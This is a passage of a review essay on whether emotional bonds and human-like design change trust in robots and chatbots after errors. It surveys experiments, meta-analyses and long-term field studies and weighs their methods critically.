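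The brain recordings have a similar problem. A sensor on the forehead showed that the expressive robot's errors raised activity in two regions, one that helps monitor uncertainty and broken norms and another that helps people work out what others intend. The motionless robot's errors did not produce this pattern. In exploratory analyses, closer coordination between the regions predicted higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, and lower trust predicted less influence. But each version of the robot had only about 25 partners. In a group that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so a weaker link could easily have gone unnoticed in the motionless group.

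The men may have felt betrayed, but the recordings also fit ordinary awkwardness. Someone who nods along attentively and then says something irrelevant is puzzling, and working out what they meant takes some effort. The researchers themselves write that the men seemed caught off guard.

The results may differ from those of *Almost Human* because the errors were of a different kind. In *Almost Human*, advisers gave wrong answers, which a human can do without being rude. Pepper broke the rules of conversation, and its nods and eye contact had suggested that it would follow them. A human-like manner could make people more patient with a machine's wrong answers but less patient with its rudeness. This would explain both results, although neither experiment tested it.

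### Oxytocin as evidence of a bond

Oxytocin plays a part in bonding between parents and children and between couples, so researchers have used it to look for something like a bond with machines. For the 2017 paper *A Little Anthropomorphism Goes a Long Way*, de Visser and his colleagues gave 84 men either oxytocin or a placebo. The men then did a pattern-recognition task with advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. Oxytocin made them trust the avatar more and follow its advice more, but it had little effect with the computer or the human.

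That result suggests oxytocin makes people more responsive to a machine's social cues. It provides little evidence about whether bonding buffers trust when a machine fails, because a dose of oxytocin doesn't give people a shared history with an avatar.

Oxytocin's general effect on trust is also in dispute. An influential early experiment found that it made people send more money in a trust game, but large replications found no such effect overall. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, by Nave, Camerer and McCullough, reviewed this research critically. More recently, *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, by Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, tested 359 men who were generally slow to trust and found that oxytocin raised their trusting behaviour by about 15%. The study was large and preregistered, so an effect in such men is fairly credible. But trusting a stranger with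 money is different from trusting a machine's answers, especially after it has got some wrong.

In the Pepper experiment, the researchers gave the men no oxytocin but measured the natural levels in their saliva. Levels rose when the robot made errors, even though trust fell. Topoglu and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of vigilance toward a partner who is breaking the rules.

Stress is a simpler possible explanation for the rise in oxytocin in the Pepper experiment. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* reports that oxytocin fell in people who touched the robot seal and stayed the same in a comparison group. Those with the lowest levels most wanted to meet PARO again. The paper cites evidence that stress raises oxytocin and suggests that PARO had put people at ease. A robot that keeps interrupting and talking nonsense could stress people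 and so raise their oxytocin. If so, that rise needn't mean that the men felt betrayed, and a rise in another experiment wouldn't show that people had bonded with a robot.

### Apologies and repeated mistakes

A machine can also try to win trust back. In *Almost Human*, de Visser and colleagues gave their advisers human-like ways of repairing trust, which largely erased the differences between computer, avatar and human. A machine's response to an error may therefore matter more than whether it has a face, and even a plain computer can apologise.

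Safety+Health's *'Three strikes'* reports that in Esterwood and Robert's experiment, the robot's four ways of repairing trust, including apologies, had all failed by its third mistake. Robert concludes that trust may recover only a limited number of times.

Fully restoring people's trust with an apology is an odd goal, though, because they would have to ignore three mistakes' worth of evidence that the robot is less reliable than it first appeared. Esterwood advises that robots master a task before trying to repair anyone's trust, according to the University of Michigan School of Information.

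The experiment can't show whether a bond would have helped, because it had no group of people attached to the robot. Such people might have forgiven it, or given up on it after the third mistake like everyone else.

A related experiment with 100 people, summarised by the online research archive CPS-VO, comes closest in this line of work to testing fondness. It again used four kinds of repair and three violations. People's existing attitudes to robots affected how well the repairs worked, and promises depended on those attitudes the most. This is plausible, because accepting a promise takes some faith in what the robot will do next. However, a good opinion of robots in general is different from an attachment to one of them.

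Trust recovered better after a single mistake in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Participants built figures from blocks, guided by either a person or Navel, the robot from the fortune-telling experiment. In the second round, their teammate gave instructions that produced the wrong figure, then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better.

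Participants trusted the robot less than the human at first, but trust fell more sharply after the human's mistake than after the robot's. Trust in the robot later returned to its starting level, while trust in the human did not quite recover. Guo had expected the robot's mistake to reduce trust more, because people tend to assume that machines don't make mistakes and react badly when they do.

The human, the more social partner, lost more trust. This could be because of betrayal, as predicted, or because trust in the human started higher and so could drop more, as the widow's did in the example above. The study was also small (Guo mentions struggling to find 40 participants). And because every teammate combined an apology, an explanation and a promise, and the last round went correctly, we can't tell which of these restored trust.

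Guo's separate scores show that people came to think better of the robot's intentions without becoming equally ready to depend on it. Their ratings of its benevolence rose over the rounds, which narrowed the gap with the human. Their willingness to rely on it returned to about where it had started, but the gap with the human on this score widened again at the end.

### Mistakes and broken promises

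Guo's robot made a mistake of skill. A machine can also appear to betray someone, which gives them reason to doubt its benevolence or integrity rather than its ability.

In *Investigating the Effect of Trust Manipulations on Affect over Time*, Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues (2020) studied broken promises with 97 people. Each participant lent money to a partner, either a human or a NAO robot named Rufus. The partner used the money in a game that involved collecting boxes in a virtual maze, and promised to return the loan plus half the earnings. In one version the partner always kept the promise, and in the other it returned less than promised in two of the rounds.

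Participants reported their mood after every round. As long as the partner kept its promises, their mood was the same with a human as with a robot. When the partner broke its promises, people with the robot felt less positive than people with the human, and their negative feelings rose more steeply. This is the opposite of the Delft result, where the human's failure did more damage.

One explanation is that people excuse a robot's clumsiness more easily than its greed. But the two studies also differ in other ways. Jessup and colleagues measured mood, and a person can be annoyed with a partner without changing their mind about its reliability. The experimenter had also told people with the robot that Rufus had "self-preservation algorithms" and might put himself first, so a broken promise would have confirmed that warning. A low payment was also slightly ambiguous, because the partner might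 not have earned enough to keep its promise. Participants could watch its progress through the maze, but they still had to judge whether bad luck or selfishness explained the low payment.

Earlier research reviewed by Jessup and colleagues found less resentment toward machines. In a game where one player proposes how to split money and the other can refuse, people rejected unfair offers from humans more often than unfair offers from a computer. Their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, rose after low offers from a human but not from a computer. The computer may have seemed to have no intentions to resent, whereas Rufus had stood up, introduced himself and been described as selfish.

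This suggests how a bond might lead people both to forgive a machine and to feel betrayed by it. If the widow's doll gets the time wrong, she can tell herself that it is muddled but means well. She can't use that excuse if she learns that it recommended a vitamin because the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation. A bond might therefore make people more forgiving when a machine is incompetent, but more hurt when it seems not to mean well. This hypothesis is reasonable, but none of these experiments tested it with people who were attached to the machine.

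### Why a human-like machine is a poor stand-in for a bond

Many of these experiments study human-likeness, which a machine has before anyone meets it, rather than bonding, which develops through what a particular person does with the machine. People became devoted to AIBO and PARO even though these robots look like animals, and van Minkelen and Konijn's participants reported no stronger bond with one robot design than with another.

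Human-likeness also changes what people expect. A robot that makes eye contact seems likely to understand when it is someone's turn to speak, so an interruption from it is more surprising. After months of bonding, interruptions should be less surprising, because the owner knows how often the robot interrupts. The Pepper experiment is therefore better evidence about broken first impressions than about relationships.

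Human-like features sometimes don't do what designers intend. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, found that simple human-like features neither made an automated agent seem human nor improved trust in it. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* compared an automated adviser pictured as a realistic humanoid with one pictured as a camera eye. The researchers predicted that the picture might change how trustworthy the adviser seemed but would not help people use it accurately, since a face carries no information about reliability. As the title indicates, people calibrated their trust better when the adviser communicated meaningful information, but not when it merely looked human.

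After an error, people could keep more trust in human-like machines than in less human-like ones without having bonded with them. Even if they lose more trust in the human-like machines, a real bond might still protect trust.

### How to test whether a bond protects trust

Topoglu's (2026) dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, came closer to a real test. In one study, people worked with a robot over four consecutive days and switched between a reliable version and one that made errors. Those who began with the reliable robot had lower activity in the front of the brain when they switched to the faulty one, while those who began with the faulty robot reported more rapport when they switched to the reliable one.

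Lower brain activity could mean that a good start made people more relaxed about errors, which would fit buffering, but it could equally mean that they had stopped paying attention. The rise in rapport is easier to explain, because a competent partner is a relief after an incompetent one. It also suggests that the effects of a bad start needn't be permanent. But four days of teamwork may not create a bond, and everyone who began with the reliable robot had also seen it work, so their reaction to later errors may reflect that experience instead.

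This last point is a problem for any test of buffering, because a good record can protect trust without affection. One simple way to estimate a machine's reliability is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record, then calculate the share of successes. After two correct reminders, the estimate is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and one error lowers it to 3 out of 5, or 60%. After 100 correct reminders, the estimate is about 99%, and one error lowers it only to about 98%. Even an owner who feels no affection for a robot should therefore lose less trust after an error if the robot has a long record of success.

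To find out whether a bond adds anything, researchers would need people with equally long and equally good records of using a robot, only some of whom were attached to it. They could randomly assign people to live for several months with either a warm robot or a plain one that gave exactly the same reminders. A further group would use a robot for the first time. Every robot would then make the same harmless error, such as announcing a phone call an hour early. The rival theories predict different losses of trust:

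| Theory | Months with a warm robot | Months with a plain robot | New robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bond protects trust | Smaller loss than with the plain robot | Small loss | Large loss |
| A bond makes errors feel like betrayal | Larger loss than with the plain robot | Small loss | Large loss |
| Only the record matters | Same loss as with the plain robot | Small loss | Large loss |

Before the error, the researchers should use Khan and Blagrove's test of preference to check that the warm robot had produced more attachment. They would also need to measure trust before and after the error, and to have some people in each group use a robot that made no error, because trust can change for other reasons. Detecting a moderate difference (*d* = 0.5) between two groups usually takes about 64 people in each, well over twice as many as met each version of Pepper.

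The most useful measure would be whether people checked the robot's reminder the next day against a printed timetable. A person might say she has forgiven the robot and yet check the timetable every time, which would mean that she still likes it but relies on it less. Someone who doesn't check may be right to trust a robot that has made one mistake in three months. If the researchers then made the robot wrong every other day, her trust ought to fall, and how quickly it fell would show whether the bond had protected her from overreacting or had stopped her from noticing that the robot no longer worked.

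## Pooled results on human-like design

Many of the experiments on goodwill, closeness and failure were too small to measure a modest effect precisely. A *meta-analysis* averages the results of many studies, so it can detect effects that single experiments miss. The main meta-analyses on this subject are about human-like design, so they give only indirect evidence about whether bonds raise trust.

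### How pooling works

Researchers search for every study that fits a set of rules, convert each result to a common unit such as *d*, and average them, giving more weight to more precise studies. Suppose a study with 20 people per group finds an effect of 0.8, and another with 200 per group finds 0.2. If the researchers assume both studies measured the same true effect, the larger one gets about ten times the weight and the average is about 0.25. But the true effect may differ between studies, perhaps because one used a talking humanoid and the other a chatbot. Allowing for this makes the weights more equal. If true effects typically lie about 0.3 from their average, the pooled estimate here rises to about 0.4.

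*I*² is the percentage of the variation in results that reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. By convention, anything above about 75% is considerable, and the average may then be a poor guide to any particular machine.

### The average effect on trust

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. Across all outcomes, human-like robots did better than plainer ones by *d* = 0.50. For trust, the difference was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 1.24, so the average effect could be small or very large.

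If trust scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, an effect of 0.73 means that a randomly chosen user of the human-like version would report more trust than a randomly chosen user of the plain version about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the design made no difference. The 70% comes from the formula Φ(*d*/√2), where *d* is the effect size and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Here 0.73 divided by 1.41 is about 0.52, and Φ(0.52) is about 0.70. The ends of the interval correspond to 56% and 81%.

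Roesler and colleagues found no consistent effect on perceived safety, empathy or task performance. The safety result is surprising if trust means a willingness to be vulnerable, because we might expect people who became more willing to depend on a robot to feel safer with it too. Perhaps some of the higher trust scores reflect a better general opinion of the robot. The task performance result suggests that a friendlier-looking robot may not make a better workmate.

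Human-like framing alone, such as introducing an unchanged robot as if it were a person, had almost no effect. This fits Christoforakos and colleagues' null result for Pepper's name, voice and gestures, though their experiment changed more than the framing.

Text chatbots have far fewer ways to seem human. Klein (2025), in *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, pooled 800 effect sizes from 142 papers on these chatbots, with 41,642 participants. Human-like cues improved people's responses by *g* = 0.36 (interval 0.27 to 0.44). By the same conversion, a random user of a human-like chatbot would respond more favourably than a random user of a plain one about 60% of the time.

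This average covers attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport and behaviour as well as trust, so it is more comparable to Roesler and colleagues' overall 0.50 than to their 0.73. Klein also found that the benefit varied with the outcome and the circumstances. The estimate is much more precise than the one for trust in robots, but that precision applies to the combined outcomes, not to trust alone.

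### Which features matter

*The Hitchhiker’s Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) compared individual social cues. It pooled 44 results on trust from 4,147 people, and counted chatbots, voice assistants and animated characters as social robots. For nine of the results, the original studies reported only that the effect was non-significant. Treating these nine as zero gives a low estimate, and leaving them out gives a high one.

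Xu and colleagues report correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1. The last two columns below are rough conversions that assume groups of equal size.

| Cue | Number of results | Correlation with trust | Approximate *d* | Chance of more trust in the human-like version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 13 | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 56–57% |
| Voice | 8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 57% |
| Language | 7 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63% |
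| Face and gaze | 6 | 0.17 to 0.28 | 0.35 to 0.58 | 60–66% |
| Movement | 8 | 0.20 to 0.31 | 0.41 to 0.65 | 62–68% |
| All cues, including touch | 44 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 0.28 to 0.35 | 58–60% |

A robot's facial expressions and movements seem to matter more than whether it has a human shape. This is plausible, since a well-timed nod is better evidence that the robot is following the conversation than a human-shaped head is. The exact ranking of features is less certain, because language comes first if unreported results are counted as zero and movement comes first otherwise.

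The categories are also rather mixed. The voice results include comparisons of human voices with synthetic ones and of a smiling voice with a neutral one. One study of an online shopping assistant supplied 640 of the 1,456 people in the voice results. The language results include a comparison of persuasive and neutral wording, so designers can't use the average for language to decide whether a robot should say "I" or make small talk.

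The overall effect in this analysis is less than half of Roesler and colleagues' 0.73, but the results are compatible because 0.28 and 0.35 both lie within their interval. One possible reason for the gap is that a robot with several human-like features gains more than a robot with one. Another is that Xu and colleagues included many machines without a body. They found larger effects on trust when the robot was physically in the room, but they tested seven such factors, so the *p*-value of 0.013 for this one is not strong evidence. Effects were smaller among university students, so the usual laboratory samples may understate how strongly other people respond.

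### Robots that look almost human

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more the more human they look, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. He thought liking would then drop sharply because the robot seems eerie, and recover only when people can no longer tell the robot from a person. This drop is called the *uncanny valley*. Mori based this idea on his own experience and conjecture, and expected movement to make the drop deeper.

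Roesler and colleagues excluded studies of the uncanny valley, so their average can't show whether the effect exists. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pooled 131 ratings of real robots from 49 studies, with 3,556 participants. All the studies used the same questionnaire, in which people scored a robot's human-likeness and likeability, usually from 1 to 5.

Liking rose with human-likeness, then levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale. It did not drop, but this is weak evidence against Mori's uncanny valley, because hardly any robot scored above 3.5 for human-likeness, which is roughly where the valley should begin. A third of the ratings were of NAO, a small plastic robot that is clearly not human.

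Human-likeness also explained only about 5% of the differences in liking within the range researchers have tested. Moving robots seemed more human-like than still ones but no more likeable. People liked robots that communicated more than mute ones, though the communicating robots did not clearly seem more human.

These results concern liking and don't establish a similar curve for trust. They suggest that designers of ordinary humanoids have little reason to worry about the uncanny valley, but the question is still open for androids with silicone skin and eyelashes. The individual studies were also small, with a typical sample of 21 people. The meta-analysis cites a warning that 20 people per group is too few to show reliably that men weigh more than women.

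### Performance and appearance

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) compared several kinds of possible influence on trust. In the ten papers that reported correlations, a robot's performance, including its reliability and rate of false alarms, had a correlation of 0.34 with trust. The robot's attributes, which included its personality, its human-likeness and how near it was, had a weaker association. Characteristics of the human (0.09) and the surroundings (0.11) had no clear association with trust.

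This is reasonable evidence that performance matters, but it doesn't establish how much more it matters than appearance. The size of an effect depends on how strongly researchers vary the cause. Making a reliable robot fail half the time is a much bigger change than adding a pair of eyes to it, and there is no natural way to make the two changes equal. The ten papers also date from 2010 or earlier, before robots could hold an open-ended conversation.

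Hancock and colleagues describe two military robots that illustrate the importance of performance. A bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts, the American medal for wounded soldiers, for its excellent work. Another system, SWORD, reached Iraq in working order, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. In Talon's case, affection seems to have followed good performance, whereas designers who make a robot charming hope that affection will lead to trust.

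A 2021 update, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, kept the division into human, robot and context but found more factors that influence trust in each. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the update again identified both performance and attributes as important, so appearance still matters alongside performance.

*A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* recommends that research on building trust focus on improving performance where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be. The advice is sensible, but the statistical support for it is weak. The study sorted experiments by the kind of risk people faced, and a comparison of these kinds was not significant. The support comes from analyzing each kind separately.

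### People as a benchmark

If human-likeness by itself produced trust, people should trust a human more than a machine that does the same job as well. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared human partners with chatbots, virtual characters or robots of matched performance.

Below zero, the figures in this table mean that the machine scored lower than the human.

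| Response to the partner | Average difference (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust reported by participants | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Generosity and other helpful behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |

People liked the machines less than humans, thought them less able and treated them less generously, but acted as though they trusted both about equally. Zhou and colleagues calculated that the data on trusting behaviour were about 13 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. The data on reported trust were less than three times as probable if there was no difference, so a small preference for humans remains possible.

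Oddly, people found machines less likeable and less competent but trusted them no less. This may be partly because the figures for likeability, competence and trust came from different studies. People may also have a vague impression that machines are less able, but set it aside when they see a machine do the task as well as a person. Either way, this is evidence that liking and trust can differ on average, as they do in individual cases.

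The result is hard to reconcile with a large effect of human-like design. If human-like features raise trust in a robot by 0.73, and people trust one another only about 0.1 more than they trust machines, we would expect people to trust human-like robots more than they trust humans. Many of the machines that Zhou and colleagues included may already have been fairly human-like, which would have narrowed the gap. People may also rate robots against other robots, so that 6 out of 7 means "very trustworthy, for a robot". Or the true effect of human-like design may lie near the bottom of Roesler and colleagues' wide interval, where Xu and colleagues put it.

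When the human and the machine looked different, people liked the machine less by 0.54. When they looked the same, the gap was only 0.06 and could be due to chance. The gap in competence also shrank, from 0.61 to 0.17. These comparisons are between different sets of studies, so appearance may not fully explain the smaller gaps.

### Social and service uses

Roesler and colleagues found that human-like design had consistent benefits for robots in social roles but not for those in service roles. This makes sense if people judge a machine by whether it suits its job. A lively face and a pleasant voice help a companion robot be good company, but they may only slow down a hotel guest who wants a room key.

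Research comparing machines with human staff also suggests that service is a difficult setting for machines. Zhou and colleagues found that people liked machines less than humans in service encounters, by 0.59, but found no clear difference in teaching or conversation. In three studies, customers also thought machines were much less committed to meeting their needs, by 0.87. This commitment is close to what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence.

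A much larger meta-analysis from marketing, by Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of customers dealing with automated or human staff. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) summarises this and one other meta-analysis as finding that customers react more negatively to the machines, but that the difference is smaller than people had assumed. Giving every service robot a face to win customers over may therefore address a fairly small problem.

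### Children and older people

The clearest evidence against human-like design comes from Stower and colleagues, who pooled 20 studies of children and some teenagers, with an average age of about 8. They separated *social trust*, the belief that a robot will keep its word, from *competency trust*, the belief that it is capable and reliable. When they analysed both kinds of trust together, participants had less competency trust in more human-like robots, by 0.26 (*p* = 0.008), but social trust did not clearly change.

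Stower and colleagues suggest that a human-like robot raises expectations that it then fails to meet. This explanation is plausible, but the finding is fragile. When they analysed competency trust alone, the effect changed direction, to +0.17, and was no longer significant. The two analyses estimated different amounts of variation between studies, which changes how much the small studies count, as the example with two studies shows. This may be why the direction reversed.

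The separate analysis also found high variation between studies (*I*² = 79%). A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 1.1. A human-like robot might therefore greatly lower or raise a child's belief in its competence, and the average gives little help in predicting which.

A more basic problem is that the human-like category covered several different things. It included expressive behaviour and also making mistakes, because earlier research had found that robots seem more human when they err. Five of the 20 studies compared a robot with an actual person. The pooled effect therefore combines the effects of friendly behaviour, mistakes and actually being human. A similar problem affects the finding that children liked the more human-like partner less, by 0.54. Part of that result comes from studies in which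 children preferred a robot to a human, and that preference is not evidence that robots should be less expressive.

Stower and colleagues also report that younger children had more trust in the robot's competence, but their figures don't clearly support this. Their model for age appears to have no intercept, which forces the estimated effect of human-likeness to be zero at birth and grow in proportion to age. A negative average effect would then produce a negative slope even if age made no difference. Their slope of −0.024 per year, multiplied by the average age of about 8, gives about −0.2, which is close to the average effect they had already found.

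The studies were too small to settle these questions. An average-sized study had only about an 11% chance of detecting the effect on competency trust, and detecting it reliably would take more than 500 children in each group.

Older people have received even less attention in these analyses, although companies design companions such as ElliQ and Hyodol for them. The median age of the samples in the uncanny valley analysis was 25, and the average age in the studies that Zhou and colleagues pooled was 29. Zhou and colleagues found no participant characteristic that reliably changed how people responded to machines compared with humans, but with so few older participants, this is weak evidence that the results apply to older people.

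### Culture

The effect of human-likeness on trust may also differ between countries. *Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026) pooled 40 publications on chatbots and found that people who saw a chatbot as more human-like tended to trust it more. The link was stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker in more *individualistic* societies, which place more emphasis on the individual over the group. In Western cultures, trust was more closely tied to how useful people found the chatbot.

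One interpretation is that people in more collectivist societies give more weight to the relationship when deciding whether to trust, while people in individualist ones look more at what they get out of the machine. But the results are correlations within surveys, compared across countries where chatbots run on different platforms and do different jobs. If the Eastern studies included more companions and the Western ones more booking services, the same pattern could appear without any cultural difference. Trust could also come first, since someone who already trusts a chatbot may be more willing to see it as human-like.

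A better test would give people in several countries the same chatbot, in equally natural translations, and randomly vary how human-like it is. Until researchers do this on a large scale, the cultural pattern is a good reason not to assume that a result from Germany or the United States holds in Korea, but it is less useful for designing a Korean chatbot.

### What pooling cannot repair

Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance but does not correct flaws that most of them share, such as brief contact. In the children's studies, a typical session lasted 17 minutes, and only two of the 20 studies involved repeated meetings over time. More studies of this kind would measure first impressions more precisely, but they would not show whether any of the extra trust lasts.

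Most of the figures also come from self-reports. Xu and colleagues excluded five papers because these measured responses through behaviour, such as how people divided resources. That made the remaining results easier to compare, but their correlations don't show whether anyone relied on a robot. Measures of practical benefit are also scarce. Qin's (2025) meta-analysis of empathy, small talk and similar skills in health chatbots covered 25 studies with 4,525 people, but too few of the studies examined health outcomes to support a firm conclusion about them.

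The definitions of trust are an even bigger problem. When a study measured affective and cognitive trust separately, Xu and colleagues averaged the two. But in the experiments on closeness, sociable behaviour appeared to raise affective trust about twice as much as cognitive trust. A robot that seemed much kinder but no more accurate could get the same average score as one that seemed slightly kinder and slightly more accurate. Someone deciding whether to believe a robot's medicine reminders would need to know which kind of robot it was. A higher score also doesn't show whether people were right to trust the robot, and misplaced trust can do harm.

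An average can combine studies whose results differ for a known reason. Zhou and colleagues pooled 17 studies of how people rated a partner's empathy, rapport and similar qualities, and found that machines scored slightly lower than humans, by 0.16. Machines scored 0.71 lower in the five studies where participants only read about a partner and imagined the encounter. In the 12 studies where people interacted with a partner, machines scored 0.08 higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. People expected machines to be much worse partners than they turned out to be, so the overall average doesn't describe either kind of encounter.

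## Long-term use of companion robots and chatbots

Companies sell companion robots and chatbots for months or years of use, but most of the pooled results come from brief sessions, which cover only a small part of the relationship. Longer studies that follow people at home, at school or in care provide good evidence that ties to machines can last. But few measured trust, so they rarely show whether people who grow close to a machine also come to trust it.

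### A robot in the classroom

In *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School for Long-Term Human-Robot Interaction*, Kanda, Sato and colleagues (2007) studied whether a robot could keep children's interest after the first excitement. They put Robovie, an interactive humanoid robot, in a classroom for two months. Robovie also estimated which children were friends, on the assumption that friends would gather around it together, and its estimates were reasonably accurate.

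Many children kept interacting with Robovie for the whole two months, and Kanda and colleagues write that the robot "seemed to have established friendly relationships with them". Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, add that the children were extremely excited at first and played with the robot less as the weeks passed. By the eighth week they treated it as an ordinary member of the class, and they made an information board about its character.

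The reported results cover interaction and friendship but not trust. A child can enjoy a robot's company for two months without believing what it says. Even the continued interaction is hard to interpret, because a child who joined a group around Robovie may have come for the group rather than the robot.

### A reading robot after four years

Zhao and McEwen's own study covers a much longer period. In 2021, twenty Toronto-area families with children aged 3 to 6 had recently bought Luka, a tabletop robot that recognises picture books through a camera and reads them aloud. Four years later, the researchers interviewed 19 of them, and 18 still had the robot, although the children had outgrown its books.

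The families used Luka much less after the first year, but 12 of the 19 still spoke of it with affection or treated it as almost alive. When its battery ran out, one nine-year-old cried, "He's dead! We killed him!" An eight-year-old who was anxious about the dark took Luka to her room because it made her feel that someone was there. This is close to what attachment theorists call a safe haven.

Keeping a robot is weaker evidence of a bond than these stories are. Eleven families valued Luka as a memento, as they might a baby's first shoes. One parent said that throwing it out would feel wrong, like throwing away a gift. The paper also gets at least one detail wrong. It reports that Family 15 gave its robot away, but elsewhere describes the same family displaying the robot under a handmade name plaque.

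Zhao and McEwen asked about feelings, memories and household uses, but not about trust, though a few remarks bear on it. Emma, who was eight, said, "I'm the teacher now and Luka is my student sometimes." She evidently still liked Luka but no longer looked to it for knowledge. In another family, Luka's spoken reminders about chores sometimes worked better than a parent's. This is the closest the study comes to showing reliance, but a child may do her chores when a robot asks because she knows her parents set the reminder.

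### PARO in care homes

Khan reports that care-home residents in long-term studies of the robot seal PARO talk to it as though it were a person. Their distress when staff take it away is one of the clearer signs of a bond with any robot. Khan gives no trust scores from these studies.

Trust questionnaires may suit PARO poorly, as Khan argues, but a resident could still trust the robot to comfort her. Researchers could observe whether she reaches for PARO when she is upset, and whether she still does after a day when a flat battery left it unresponsive. Observation would also suit residents with dementia, who may find questionnaires difficult, but it would not show whether they would believe what a talking robot told them.

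A resident may be distressed because she misses PARO, having something soft to hold, or the attention from staff that comes with a visit. Replacing PARO with a soft toy on some days and with an identical seal on others would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Older people who live at home can describe their feelings more fully, but even they may say little about trust. Sweeney quotes participants in de Graaf and colleagues' study of the rabbit-like robot, and only one of them mentions trust, saying, "I only trusted it [the robot] when it believed me." The speaker may have meant that they took the robot seriously only once it responded sensibly. If so, their trust depended more on the robot's performance than on affection for it.

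### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Chatbots are easier to study at scale because researchers can give thousands of people different versions of the same one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) took this approach with five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. The researchers made them using a *steering vector*, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a chosen trait. The most relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had experiences and gradually disclosed things about themselves.

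The main trial randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of the versions. They talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Average advantage of relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
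| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | 2.5 |

Every difference except the one for helpfulness was statistically significant. The plausible range for helpfulness runs from about −1.9 to 2.3, so the sociable manner made little difference, if any, to how useful people found the chatbot. In the short laboratory studies of closeness, by contrast, belief in a robot's competence seemed to rise about half as much as affective trust. Helpfulness differs from competence, since people might think a chatbot knowledgeable without finding it very useful. Still, this trial was far larger than those experiments, and it gives no sign that a month of growing closeness made people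 find the chatbot more helpful.

The result for reliance is harder to interpret because the measure combined acting on the chatbot's advice and using its information with wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. Someone who wants to talk to a chatbot again may only enjoy its company. The difference was also small, and a *p*-value of 0.042 is weak evidence by itself.

The subject of conversation mattered more. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British political issues. Those who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance and rated the chatbot 4.3 points less helpful. Much of the gap in reliance is unsurprising, since political discussions seldom produce advice that a person can act on the next day. But the result shows that people can report relying more on a chatbot in conversations they find less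 helpful.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied whether the chatbot could draw on a participant's earlier conversations. This had no clear effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Some participants in the fortune-telling experiment had said the robot's memory was one reason they trusted it, but this much larger trial suggests that memory alone may have less effect than they thought.

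In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also felt less understood over the month, but they became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew more with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", in which people keep seeking something they enjoy less.

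Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people are often sad when a pleasant routine ends. The end of a routine can't easily explain why sadness rose more steeply with the relationship-seeking versions, but the evidence for that difference is modest (*p* = 0.045). The month of conversation did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health.

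Comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 and was high in every group, including groups that used a cold chatbot. The other signs of attachment averaged between about 42 and 50. People will evidently tell a chatbot personal things without feeling close to it, so willingness to confide is poor evidence of a bond. It may not be good evidence of trust either, if people don't consider who could read the conversation.

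### A year on Character.AI

Outside experiments, people choose their own chatbot and can stop whenever they like. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people talk with fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personalities. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using the service.

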